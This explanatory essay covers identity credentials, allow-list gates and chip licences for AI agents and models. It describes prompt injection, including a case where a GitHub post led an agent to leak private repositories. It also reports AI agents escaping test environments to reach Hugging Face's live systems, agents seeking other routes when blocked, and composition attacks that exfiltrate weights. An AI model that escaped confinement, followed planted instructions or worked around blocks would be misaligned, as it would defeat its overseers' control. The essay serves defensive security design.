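*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets Claude, an AI agent, speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service built on another company's model, while a group of small, cheap agents probes nearby access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist. An AI that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, but nobody claims that AI.

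An agent and its seventeen copies could count as one agent because they began identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. Thin identity connects each action to the person or company behind it, much as banking rules connect a payment to a known customer. Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They want both because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and punishing the human won't always change what the agent does.

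Cryptography suits thin identity much better than thick identity. A certificate can tie a key to the hospital, but it can't establish the goals of whatever program uses the key. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal remedy, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and face lawsuits, and an action would legally count as the corporation's only if it had the corporation's digital certificate. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and corporations that chose badly would eventually run out of money.

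Market selection can be slow, though, and a corporation that trusted the wrong AI could do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. To stop one copy of an AI, the hospital needs to give each copy its own credential, but it doesn't need to know whether the copies share a goal.

### A copy, a helper and a new model

If the agent's private key is in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the whole agent gets the key too, and both the original and the copy will pass every check. Keeping the key in protected hardware prevents this. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adds a counter as a further safeguard, so each signature must include a higher number than the one before.

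Suppose someone clones the agent and its key after it has numbered its latest request 41. The original and the clone will both number their next request 42. The records service accepts whichever arrives first, then revokes the credential when it receives the second. The clone may have got one request through by then. If the original had already finished its work, no second 42 would arrive and the clone could continue unnoticed.

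An agent could share its credential with a helper it starts. The log would then list the work of both under one agent, and the hospital couldn't revoke the helper's access without also revoking the agent's. Separate credentials solve this, but their number can grow quickly. Techzine's *Securing agentic AI is still about getting the basics right* quotes Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, warning about "run-away agents that are cloning themselves". Curry also expects some agents to represent several people. If Dr Brandt shares an agent with a colleague, an ID that permanently names her would be wrong whenever the colleague uses the agent.

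Premise 2 is hardest to satisfy when the model changes mid-task. Halfway through a letter, the hospital's software might switch from Harrow 2.1 to a cheaper model because the server is busy. The process keeps running with the same memory, key and certificate. The operator and Dr Brandt haven't changed either, so most of the ID is still correct, but the hospital has never tested the model now writing the letter.

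Including the hash of the weights in the ID would reveal the switch, as long as trusted software checks the weights whenever they change. This is feasible if the model runs on the hospital's own attested server. But many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's machines, so a report about the agent's server contains nothing about the weights. The other company would have to attest its machines too, and tie each answer to the model that produced it. Ganesan mentions a 2026 draft protocol that would bind an agent's identity to hardware attestation of its model and policy.

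### Certificates that expire within hours

Many agents have no identity of their own. They use a person's password or an API key, a secret string that a program sends to a service to get access. As NIST points out, an API key doesn't prove identity, because it works for anyone who has it. People also tend to leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

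One alternative is SPIFFE, a framework for identifying an organisation's running programs, which it calls workloads. When the letter agent starts, a small program on the same server examines it from outside. It might compare the account the agent runs under and the software image it came from with a description an administrator registered earlier. If they match, the agent receives a certificate for a name such as spiffe://hospital.example/letters. The certificate typically expires within hours, and the system keeps renewing it while the agent runs.

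The agent therefore needs no starting password that a thief could find in a file. But an attacker who controls the agent can keep getting renewals, much as Fox Tempest kept getting new certificates.

*Agent Identity Security*, a guide from the software company Permit.io, calls workload identity necessary but insufficient. A SPIFFE certificate proves which runtime is making a request, but it doesn't show that Dr Brandt asked for it. Two copies of an agent that fit the same description also normally get the same name, though each can have its own key.

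### From the doctor to the records service

Suppose Dr Brandt asks for a discharge letter for patient 318, and the agent starts a helper to look up the blood tests. With suitable software, the request could travel as follows:

1. Dr Brandt logs in with her passkey, and the hospital's login server issues a token, which is a signed statement of her identity and permissions with an expiry time.
2. The agent presents this token to the server together with proof of its own identity, such as its SPIFFE certificate. The server returns a new token that lists Dr Brandt as the subject and the agent as the actor. It allows the agent to read patient 318's file and draft one letter in the next fifteen minutes.
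3. The agent starts the helper, which gets its own certificate.
4. The server exchanges the agent's token for a narrower one. Dr Brandt is still the subject, but the helper is now the actor and may only read patient 318's blood tests, for five minutes.
5. The helper sends this token to the records service, along with a fresh signature from its own key.
6. The records service checks the token, the signature and Dr Brandt's right to see this patient, then returns the results.

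The exchanges in steps 2 and 4 use an extension of OAuth called token exchange. Neither the agent nor the helper ever holds Dr Brandt's passkey. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a similar arrangement in its own service, where a token carries the user's details so that other services can apply that user's permissions.

The signature in step 5 protects against token theft. An ordinary token, called a bearer token, works for whoever presents it. Under the Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard, the server ties the token to the helper's public key. For every request, the helper signs a short message that includes the service's address and the time. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce that signature, and an old signed message won't work for a new request. But Ganesan notes that OAuth doesn't specify where to store the private key. If the key is in a file next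 to the token, malware can steal both.

The narrow permissions matter if the blood test report contains a hidden instruction to fetch every patient's file, an attack called prompt injection. The helper may well try to obey, but the records service will refuse because the token covers only patient 318.

Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which this protection was missing. A malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent had a single token for everything the user could access.

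Token exchange doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. A badly configured login server could give the helper everything that Dr Brandt may do. A token can list every agent in the chain, but under the standard, services base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the limits along the whole chain. No token can stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, for instance by putting the wrong dose in patient 318's letter.

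### Keys outside the model's reach

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is meant to give agents the protection that passkeys give people. An agent can't operate a passkey because each use requires a human gesture. The design therefore puts the agent's keys in a separate program, the authenticator, which runs outside the agent's account and stores them in secure hardware where possible. The design treats the model and every program it starts as untrusted. They can send the authenticator requests to sign but can't read the keys.

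The model also can't choose which website a signature is valid for. Suppose a planted instruction sends the letter agent to a fake copy of the records service. The runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its connections, reads the site's actual address from the encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. As with Ines's passkey, no key exists for the fake address, so the authenticator can't sign.

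Before the agent can use any of these keys, Dr Brandt has to sign a mandate. It lists the services the agent may contact, the actions it may take, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date. Her existing passkey can sign the mandate because its hash replaces the usual random challenge. If the agent starts a helper, the helper's mandate can't be broader than the agent's.

For an action that needs approval, such as emailing the letter, the authenticator sends a summary to Dr Brandt's phone. Her signature covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it for another email. Ganesan accepts that approval fatigue is still a risk.

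Each signed request also includes an assurance level, which a service can use to decide what to allow:

| Level | How the system protects the agent's keys |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or through cloud workload identity alone |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM chip, though the agent's software isn't isolated |
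| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |

These levels are separate from NIST's AAL1 to AAL3, which grade human logins. A package registry might require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software, while a public library catalogue could accept AL0.

AL3 is less secure than it looks if the operator is dishonest. It relies on the same kind of Intel and AMD protections that Chuang and colleagues defeated, and Ganesan's threat model excludes physical attacks. On a developer's laptop, the authenticator has to keep track of the programs it launched, because most desktop operating systems can't attest which program asked for a signature. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check.

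The design has no test results. Ganesan hasn't built a full version or measured its performance, and the security analysis is informal. In it, Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and thinks it would have blocked three and contained the other two.

The strongest of these judgements concerns a 2025 attack through Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. Malicious versions of Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keeping keys in hardware would have left no agent credentials on disk to collect. The judgement about Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread by using stolen tokens to publish infected packages, is less convincing. A stolen token would no longer work on another machine, but on an infected machine the defence would partly depend on developers refusing to approve a malicious release. They might approve it if it looked like the update they were expecting.

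### NIST's ten tenets

Alan Chan and others proposed IDs for AI systems in a 2024 paper of the same name. Arbel and colleagues list this proposal among the approaches that could solve the thin identity problem but not the thick one. In 2025, according to Ganesan, South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and a related login standard so that people could delegate limited authority to agents.

On 5 February 2026, NIST published a concept paper for a demonstration project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and requested comments by 2 April. It asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and how to give it the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The project covers agents that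 act through tools. It excludes systems consisting only of a language model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

NIST also asked in the paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. SpruceID, a digital identity company, replied that identity should persist but permissions should be brief and specific to a task. It would also trace every agent's authority back to a legally responsible person. This seems sensible for the hospital. The letter agent can keep the same ID for a year without keeping access to patient 318, and an investigator can still find everything it did.

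In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said that the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes what he wants as essentially a digital birth certificate for each agent. Cossa said that security practice usually grants as little access as possible, whereas the new habit is to give an agent everything it needs to work independently. His office planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn.

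A record of who launched an agent and when is like a birth certificate, but it isn't enough to authenticate the agent. The agent would also need a private key, and somebody would have to update its certificate whenever the model changed.

In September NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Its ten principles for agent identity followed on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They draw on more than 600 responses to the concept paper. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their main requirements:

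- every agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- people step in when the stakes rise;
- the rules on what an agent may do are separate from its own decisions about what to try;
- a tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows its actions.

Organisations need to combine the tenets to stop some attacks. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone without access tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The letter agent would be a confused deputy if a planted sentence made it email a stranger's records. To prevent this, the hospital has to record whom the agent is acting for and limit its access accordingly. It also needs rules outside the model that decide each request the same way every time.

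NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update, which doesn't say which ones are unmet. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, suggests where some of the gaps may be. It says that standards may not exist for balancing security and convenience when agents ask people for help. It also says that work on limiting permissions as one agent delegates to another is still developing, and that work on issuing credentials to consumers' agents is at an early stage. The demonstration project is supposed to help close the gaps and end with a practical guide based on laboratory work with commercial products.

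### Privacy and small developers

Services can track a person whose agent uses the same ID everywhere. If Dr Brandt's shopping agent shows the same ID to a pharmacy and a bookshop, the two can combine their records and learn more about her than either knew. Ganesan's design uses a different key for each service, but the hardware attestation behind the keys may still link them. Sending only the assurance level reduces the problem, and Ganesan leaves a fuller solution based on anonymous credentials to future work.

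The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* describes a framework in which an agent has a different pseudonym at each service. A pharmacy and a bookshop, for example, then couldn't match their records by ID alone. But thin identity requires that someone can trace an agent to a person after it causes harm. If a company keeps the list that connects pseudonyms to people, anyone who steals the list or forces the company to hand it over can use it to link the records. Use of the list could require a court order, but that wouldn't stop a thief.

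Strict requirements could also exclude small developers. A large company can rent servers that reach AL3 and pay staff to manage certificates. A student with an old laptop may only reach AL0, so a service that requires AL2 would reject the student's agent even if it is harmless. Higher levels depend on keys that hardware makers and cloud companies control, which gives those companies some influence over whose agents can work. Carlson conceded a similar point about licences.

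Services can limit the damage by matching the level they require to the risk. The student's agent shouldn't need special hardware to read public web pages, but a service can reasonably require a higher level before the agent publishes code that thousands of companies will install. Ganesan also tries to keep costs down by building on systems many services already use, such as OAuth and SSH. That would help services more than it would help the student, who would still need better hardware to reach a higher level.

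### Agents with no ID

A criminal can run a freely available model on a private computer without registering it. The operator can also pass an agent off as a person by giving it that person's username and password. Honest users share their credentials with agents too, for convenience. NIST says that businesses with consumer customers may struggle to tell such an agent from a human, and that users will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

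A rule that every agent must show an ID is hard to enforce on the open web, because a website would have to detect that a visitor is an agent before rejecting it for lacking an ID. The website could instead ask every visitor for either an agent ID or a personhood credential, which proves that a human is present. That would burden millions of ordinary visitors, and a person could still pass the check and then let an agent take over.

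The hospital is in a much better position because its records service already has a list of who should have access. The service can reject every request without a valid credential, whether it comes from a person or a program, so an unregistered agent would have to steal or borrow a credential. Hardware-held keys make stealing harder, but they don't stop a doctor from letting an unapproved agent use a session she has already opened.

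Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate could require banks, shops and cloud providers to ask for IDs, which would limit where unregistered agents could operate. It could also punish operators who ignore it, but investigators would have to find them without the help of an ID.

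## Refusing to run what has not been approved, inside one organisation

Proving the identity of a chip, model or agent achieves nothing unless a machine acts on the proof. The argument's third premise is that every machine able to run a component checks whether it is approved and refuses to run it if it is not. An organisation that owns its machines has the best chance of making this true, because it can install the check on all of them.

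The point where a machine makes this check is called a gate. The gate compares each component with the allow-list and blocks any that isn't on it. When an engineer orders the hospital's server to load Harrow 2.1, the gate verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and looks for that version on the list. The server loads the model only if all three checks pass.

By default, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, will fetch and run any software package it is pointed to, even if someone has swapped the package since the company built it. The payments company Block therefore wrote a plug-in that checks a package's signature before Kubernetes accepts it.

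The gate has to check the software as well as the person releasing it. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a developer who releases a test version by accident, and another who skips the tests because they are in a hurry. Both could be properly logged in and have permission to release software.

### Warnings and broken checkers

A gate can also let unapproved components run but send someone a warning. This is a sensible way to start, since it shows which legitimate programs a strict gate would block. But a warning doesn't stop an unapproved program, which could copy a model's weights within minutes, so someone would have to read the warning and stop the program before it finished.

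The organisation must also decide what the gate does when the checker is down. If the gate lets everything through, an attacker who can't forge a signature can try to crash the checker instead. If it blocks everything, a crash stops the hospital from loading even approved models. Doctors can write their own discharge letters for a day if the software that drafts them can't load, but the hospital might not accept the same outage in software that monitors patients in intensive care.

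One compromise is to keep a signed copy of the allow-list on every server. During an outage, the server could still load whatever is on its copy and refuse everything else. It would also load any model the hospital had withdrawn since the copy was made, so the copy should expire after a day or so.

### Google's check on its own engineers

In a white paper, Google (2019) describes Binary Authorization for Borg, a gate meant to stop an employee acting alone, or someone with an employee's stolen login, from running a program that reads users' data. Borg is the system that runs Google's services, with hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines.

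Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how a program normally gets to run:

1. An engineer writes a change to the code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program. It also signs a record of the source code, the build settings and the program's hash.
3. The build system packs the program into a container, a bundle that includes the other software it needs.
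4. Someone asks Borg to run the container under the identity of a particular service, such as email.
5. Borg's central controller asks the gate whether the program meets that service's policy.
6. If it does, the controller issues a certificate and starts the program, which uses the certificate to request data from other services. If it doesn't, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person who asked has permission to run that service.

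Tying the certificate to the check makes premise 3 less demanding. Suppose an engineer finds a forgotten server with no gate and runs an unreviewed program there. The program would have no certificate, so the services that hold users' data should reject its requests. Google therefore doesn't need a gate on every machine, as long as it protects the data and the system that issues certificates. Requiring certificates wouldn't help once someone had copied a model's weights, because a program that already has the file doesn't need to request it.

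By default, the policy also covers the settings a program starts with. Otherwise, an engineer could use a reviewed backup program to steal data by changing the address it sends copies to. Changes to the policy also require review, so an engineer can't quietly exempt their own program.

In an emergency, an engineer can override the gate by setting a flag and writing a justification. The system logs the job, with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Engineers can use the same override if the gate breaks down. Google therefore blocks new programs during a failure unless a person decides otherwise, which seems safer than letting everything through automatically. But a dishonest engineer could use the override to read data before either team responds, and Google doesn't say how often engineers use the override.

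Enforcement is also weaker once a program is running. Google checks running programs against the latest policies at least once a day, but when it finds a violation it only notifies the service's owners. A program that loses its approval can keep running until the owners act.

Services without access to sensitive data can also have looser policies or no gate at all, and a few others have permission to skip the check before a program starts. Google often can't apply its own review standards to every change that outside developers make to open-source code. Even so, Lees and Chuvakin (2025), both at Google Cloud, were still presenting the system as Google's practice in November 2025.

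### Apple's check by the user's own device

Google's gate protects users, but they have no way to check it. Apple gives the user's device a part in the decision. Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for AI requests that are too complex for a phone or laptop to handle alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the following process:

1. Apple records the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log.
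2. When a server starts, its security processor loads a list of permitted code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. Nobody can change the list while the server is running.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains the certificates and attested measurements of a small group of servers.
4. The device compares the measurements with the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.
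5. A server answers the request and deletes the user's data.

The server runs only code on its list, and the device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a logged release. If someone started a server with different software, the device would still withhold the data as long as the attestation was accurate.

Apple accepts tighter restrictions than Google to make this work. Its servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to type commands on a distant machine, and they can't compile new code while running. Apple's staff have no emergency access that would bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage. This is practical partly because the servers only answer requests with finished models. A research team that changed its code every hour would find it very hard to work under these rules.

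The device's check ultimately depends on Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the attestation can guarantee to users. Apple could in principle certify a server that misreported its software. Several Apple teams cross-check the hardware before a server gets its certificate, and an outside observer monitors the process. This should make it difficult for one rogue employee to get a bad server certified, but it offers less protection against Apple itself. Apple also writes the software on the user's device that makes the check.

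Publishing the software lets outsiders look for flaws, though possibly not before people start using it. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update is available. A phone could therefore send data for up to three months to software that no outsider has examined. If the software turned out to be malicious, the log would preserve the evidence.

Apple has made inspection fairly easy. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download a release, run it on a Mac and test it with demonstration models. Apple also pays $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

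### Checking all code on the AI chips

Google and Apple mainly want to protect users' data, whereas the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to protect the AI models themselves. Under the draft, machines with direct access to the protected weights belong in isolated networks called "weight enclaves", where its allow-list applies.

The draft requires signed code on the AI chips too. NIST's general security controls call for checking software before installation, while SL5 would have each chip check a signature before it runs any code, including the small programs that perform single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the server's ordinary processor could send the GPU a program that reads the weights.

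An attacker can misuse approved operations by combining them, so signatures alone don't solve the problem. Suppose one approved operation copies numbers from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second sends the contents of an output area to the user. Both are harmless in normal use, but a compromised server could make the chip copy the weights into the output area piece by piece and send them out as if they were answers.

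Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or the developer could merge several operations into one larger program and verify that it doesn't leak data. The second option doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may be more work for the AI developer.

Current chips don't meet SL5's requirement that the AI chip enforce the rule itself. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, code verification depends on a protected area in the ordinary processor, the kind of protection that Chuang and colleagues defeated with cheap equipment. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI developers need to start working with chip makers early. Their goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

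The draft doesn't show that any developer already works this way. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but it includes a disclaimer that contributors don't necessarily endorse its contents. Outsiders would also struggle to check a developer's claims because, as Brundage and colleagues note, many of the details are legitimately confidential. The independent audits they propose would cover a company's security practices and the models it uses only internally.

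Google develops AI models, and its description of its own gate lists the iterative development of machine-learning code among the few cases that don't suit human review before deployment. Google says other controls make up for the missing review but doesn't describe them. The exception could cover a large part of an AI laboratory's daily work.

### Checking what an agent does

An AI agent may write a program, run it and discard it within a minute. Requiring a person to approve each program would make such an agent nearly useless. NVIDIA instead limits what the agent and its programs can access.

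NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) cites reports from several AI laboratories of agents that escaped test environments and reached systems they weren't allowed to use. The platform has two main parts, an open-source program called OpenShell and an optional hardware monitor called Sentry.

OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and other programs. The agent can reach the network only through a separate program, the supervisor, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. The supervisor checks each outgoing request against a policy and refuses any that the policy doesn't allow.

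For example, the hospital could let its letter agent read from the records service but not write to it. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that these limits also apply to code the agent generates and any other agents it starts. OpenShell can also keep real passwords and keys outside the sandbox, so an agent can use a service without seeing them.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature, off by default, for handling refusals. After a request fails, the agent can propose a narrow change to the network policy, and a developer approves or rejects it from outside the sandbox. Approval covers only the exact rule, so the agent's explanation can't widen the permission, but it could still persuade a tired developer to approve a bad rule.

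The ability to ask may be useful because refusals can cause problems. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), NVIDIA says that agents can stray from their task when they encounter a blocked action or a missing tool. If the letter agent can't open a file, it may look for another way to get access. A gate for agents therefore has to withstand repeated attempts to get around it, even if nobody intended an attack.

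Sentry is meant to catch an agent that gets past OpenShell. It runs on a separate NVIDIA processor, the BlueField-4, which handles data moving in and out of the server. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this processor sits on the only path between the agent and its AI model, so cutting that path would stop the agent from deciding what to do next. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can stop or quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

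NVIDIA told Reuters that the platform could have prevented a breach earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and reached the live systems of the model library Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since blocking all connections outside an approved list would have removed many of the agents' options. But those agents combined several software vulnerabilities with stolen credentials, and OpenShell could have vulnerabilities too. The claim is also hypothetical, and NVIDIA sells the hardware. HotHardware notes that NVIDIA has given few details of how Sentry detects and contains threats, and that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

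More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft, but it is unclear from this figure how many rely on it to control important agents. The software is also still changing in basic ways. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security tools, reports that version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, prevented OpenShell's gateways from starting unless someone had set up authentication. This is the right default, but it was introduced a month after the launch.

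### An approved interpreter

Suppose the hospital's allow-list includes Python, a program that carries out instructions written in the Python language. An attacker writes a short script that copies patients' records and uses Python to run it. The gate finds Python on the list and lets it start. A simple gate does not check the script, which it treats as a text file that Python opens.

The hospital could put individual scripts on the allow-list, as NIST's guidance permits, but it would also have to stop people from typing instructions directly into Python. Google's default policy partly addresses this problem by requiring a review of the settings and arguments a program starts with, which can include the name of a script. SL5 prohibits interactive coding within weight enclaves.

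Listing approved scripts works for a payroll program that changes twice a year, but not for an agent that writes new scripts all day. The hospital has to assume that some of the agent's scripts will be harmful and limit what any of them can reach, as OpenShell does.

The two methods can work together. Red Hat supplies signed copies of the OpenShell sandbox and of the software that runs several popular coding agents. A load-time gate can check that the sandbox and the agent's software are genuine, and the sandbox can then restrict the code that the agent writes. If an attacker could replace the sandbox with a modified copy, they could remove its restrictions.

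### An approved model with a harmful instruction

A language model resembles an interpreter because its behaviour depends on the text it receives. Harrow 2.1 has the same hash whether it is drafting an accurate letter or being told to leave out a drug allergy. The hospital can approve the system prompt along with the model, but it can't approve every message in advance, because doctors' requests and patients' records vary.

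SL5 treats harmful inputs as malicious code and requires developers to screen external data. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best current defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Filtering incoming text therefore gives less assurance than checking signatures, because an attacker would have to break the cryptography or steal a key to forge an approval.

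Limits on actions help when a harmful instruction calls for an action the agent never needs to take, such as sending records to an unknown address, but they are much less useful when the harm looks like ordinary work. The letter agent must be able to write about drugs and send letters to family doctors, so a rule based on the destination would not stop a letter that omits an allergy. The hospital would need to check the letter's contents separately, perhaps by comparing them with the patient's list of allergies before sending it.

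### An approved program with a flaw

Suppose the software that loads Harrow 2.1 has a bug that lets an attacker take control of that software by sending a specially written request. The hospital tested and signed the software, so the gate correctly let it start. The attacker can now use whatever access the software has, and the gate won't detect the attack because the file on disk hasn't changed.

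Apple's design limits the damage an attacker can do. Apple wrote the parts that first handle requests in a programming language that prevents common memory errors, and separated them from the rest of the system. An attacker who finds a bug can't add new code to the running server and has to work with the code already there. Each server discards the encryption keys for its stored data at every restart, which makes data written before then unreadable. An attacker might still be able to read a request while the server is processing it.

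Once somebody discovers the flaw, the hospital should remove the program from its allow-list. Servers will then refuse to start it, but copies already running will continue. The hospital needs to stop those separately, which could interrupt doctors' work. Strict checks at loading time should therefore come with a plan for replacing running programs quickly.

### Research speed

Human review is probably the largest burden that a strict gate places on a research laboratory. Suppose Harrow has 50 researchers who each want to run ten changed versions of their code a day. If a colleague spends 15 minutes on each version, the reviews take 125 hours a day, the full-time work of almost 16 people. The researchers also have to wait for the reviews, and some may look for ways around the gate.

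These numbers are invented. Google's account doesn't measure how long its reviews delay work or how many harmful programs the gate has stopped, so it is hard to calculate whether the security is worth the delay. Google does report some savings from using the gate to automate checks for financial rules that staff used to do by hand. It also found the gate easier to adopt because most teams already shared the same tools and reviewed one another's code. A laboratory where every team has its own tools would find it harder to adopt.

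Signing without human review takes much less work. Harrow's build system could automatically sign every program it produces and keep the source code. The gate would then block programs from anywhere else, and investigators could trace a harmful program to its source. But a researcher could still run harmful code that nobody else had read, so this would be a poor way to protect the weights of Harrow's best model.

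A sensible arrangement is to require full review only where a mistake could do serious harm. SL5 does this by allowing unreviewed experiments, including those written by AI models, to run on machines outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. Harrow's researchers could test most ideas there on smaller models and submit code for review when they need the protected weights. This depends on the confinement holding, and the Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents can sometimes escape confinement.

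Besides the burden of code review, the enclaves require large data transfers between them to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Some safety research would also become slower. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so SL5 puts their work inside an enclave. They couldn't edit and run code there interactively, even though they often need to see one result before deciding what to look for next. They could practise on less sensitive models outside the enclave, though what they learn might not carry over to the protected one.

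## Licences and location checks built into AI chips

Premise 3 is harder to satisfy on machines that someone else owns. Harrow doesn't own the hospital's GPU, and the US government doesn't own the chips that Nvidia sells in Malaysia, so neither can stop the owner from deleting a gate made of ordinary software.

Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want to build the check into the chip. Milder proposals only require the chip to prove roughly where it is, and people decide what to do with that information. Under stricter ones, the chip stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence.

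### Permission that runs out

An offline licence is a signed permission that a chip needs in order to work. It contains an expiry date and a budget, which is the number of operations the chip may perform. The chip checks the licence by itself, so the owner can download it or carry it into a sealed data centre on a memory stick. For the hospital's GPU 4417, a renewal could go as follows:

1. The GPU generates a nonce, and the hospital sends it to the licence issuer with proof of the chip's identity.
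2. The issuer decides whether this chip may keep running. If so, it signs a licence that contains the nonce, the budget and the expiry date.
3. The hospital loads the licence onto the GPU.
4. The GPU checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and makes sure that the nonce is its own.
5. As the GPU works, it subtracts from the budget. When the budget reaches zero or the date passes, it slows down or stops.

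The nonce keeps the hospital from using one licence twice or on two GPUs. The budget and the expiry date make up for each other's weaknesses. A budget needs only a counter, but a smuggler could store the GPU for two years and then use the whole budget. An expiry date prevents this if the chip has a clock that its owner can't turn back.

Ansari describes a design from RAND in which a GPU falls to 1% of normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features. This suggests that customers will accept chips with locks, but someone who only wants an extra feature has much less reason to attack the lock than someone about to lose nearly all of a chip's performance.

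Another design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads the check over thousands of small blocks. Each block verifies licences, keeps its own allowance and controls a piece of circuitry the chip needs. If the allowance runs out, that piece stops and the chip no longer works properly. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks. But Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use.

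A cheaper option is to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations and memory use, and let the licence set a maximum. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined owner.

### How long a licence should last

If a government required 30-day licences for 100,000 chips and renewals were spread evenly, the issuer would sign one about every 26 seconds. A computer can easily do this, but it is hard to decide whether each chip should still be licensed.

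If the issuer learns that smugglers have taken a chip, it can refuse the next renewal, but the chip may run for up to 30 more days. One-day licences would cut that delay to at most a day. The issuer would have to renew a licence every 0.86 seconds, which is still easy. However, if its computers failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would stop, including the hospital's. With 30-day licences, owners could renew ten days early, and no chip would stop unless the failure lasted more than ten days.

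Thirty days is a long time for 100,000 fast chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they can perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An owner who had just lost permission could, in theory, still train a model using 26 times that amount. Real training runs use only part of a chip's speed, but even a third of it would be enough to exceed the threshold.

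A small enough budget could prevent this. To keep all 100,000 chips below a combined total of 10²⁵ operations, each chip's budget could be at most 10²⁰, which a busy chip uses up in about 28 hours, so honest owners would need daily renewals. Every operation also uses up the budget equally, whether the chip is training a dangerous model or drafting discharge letters.

### Location from signal delay

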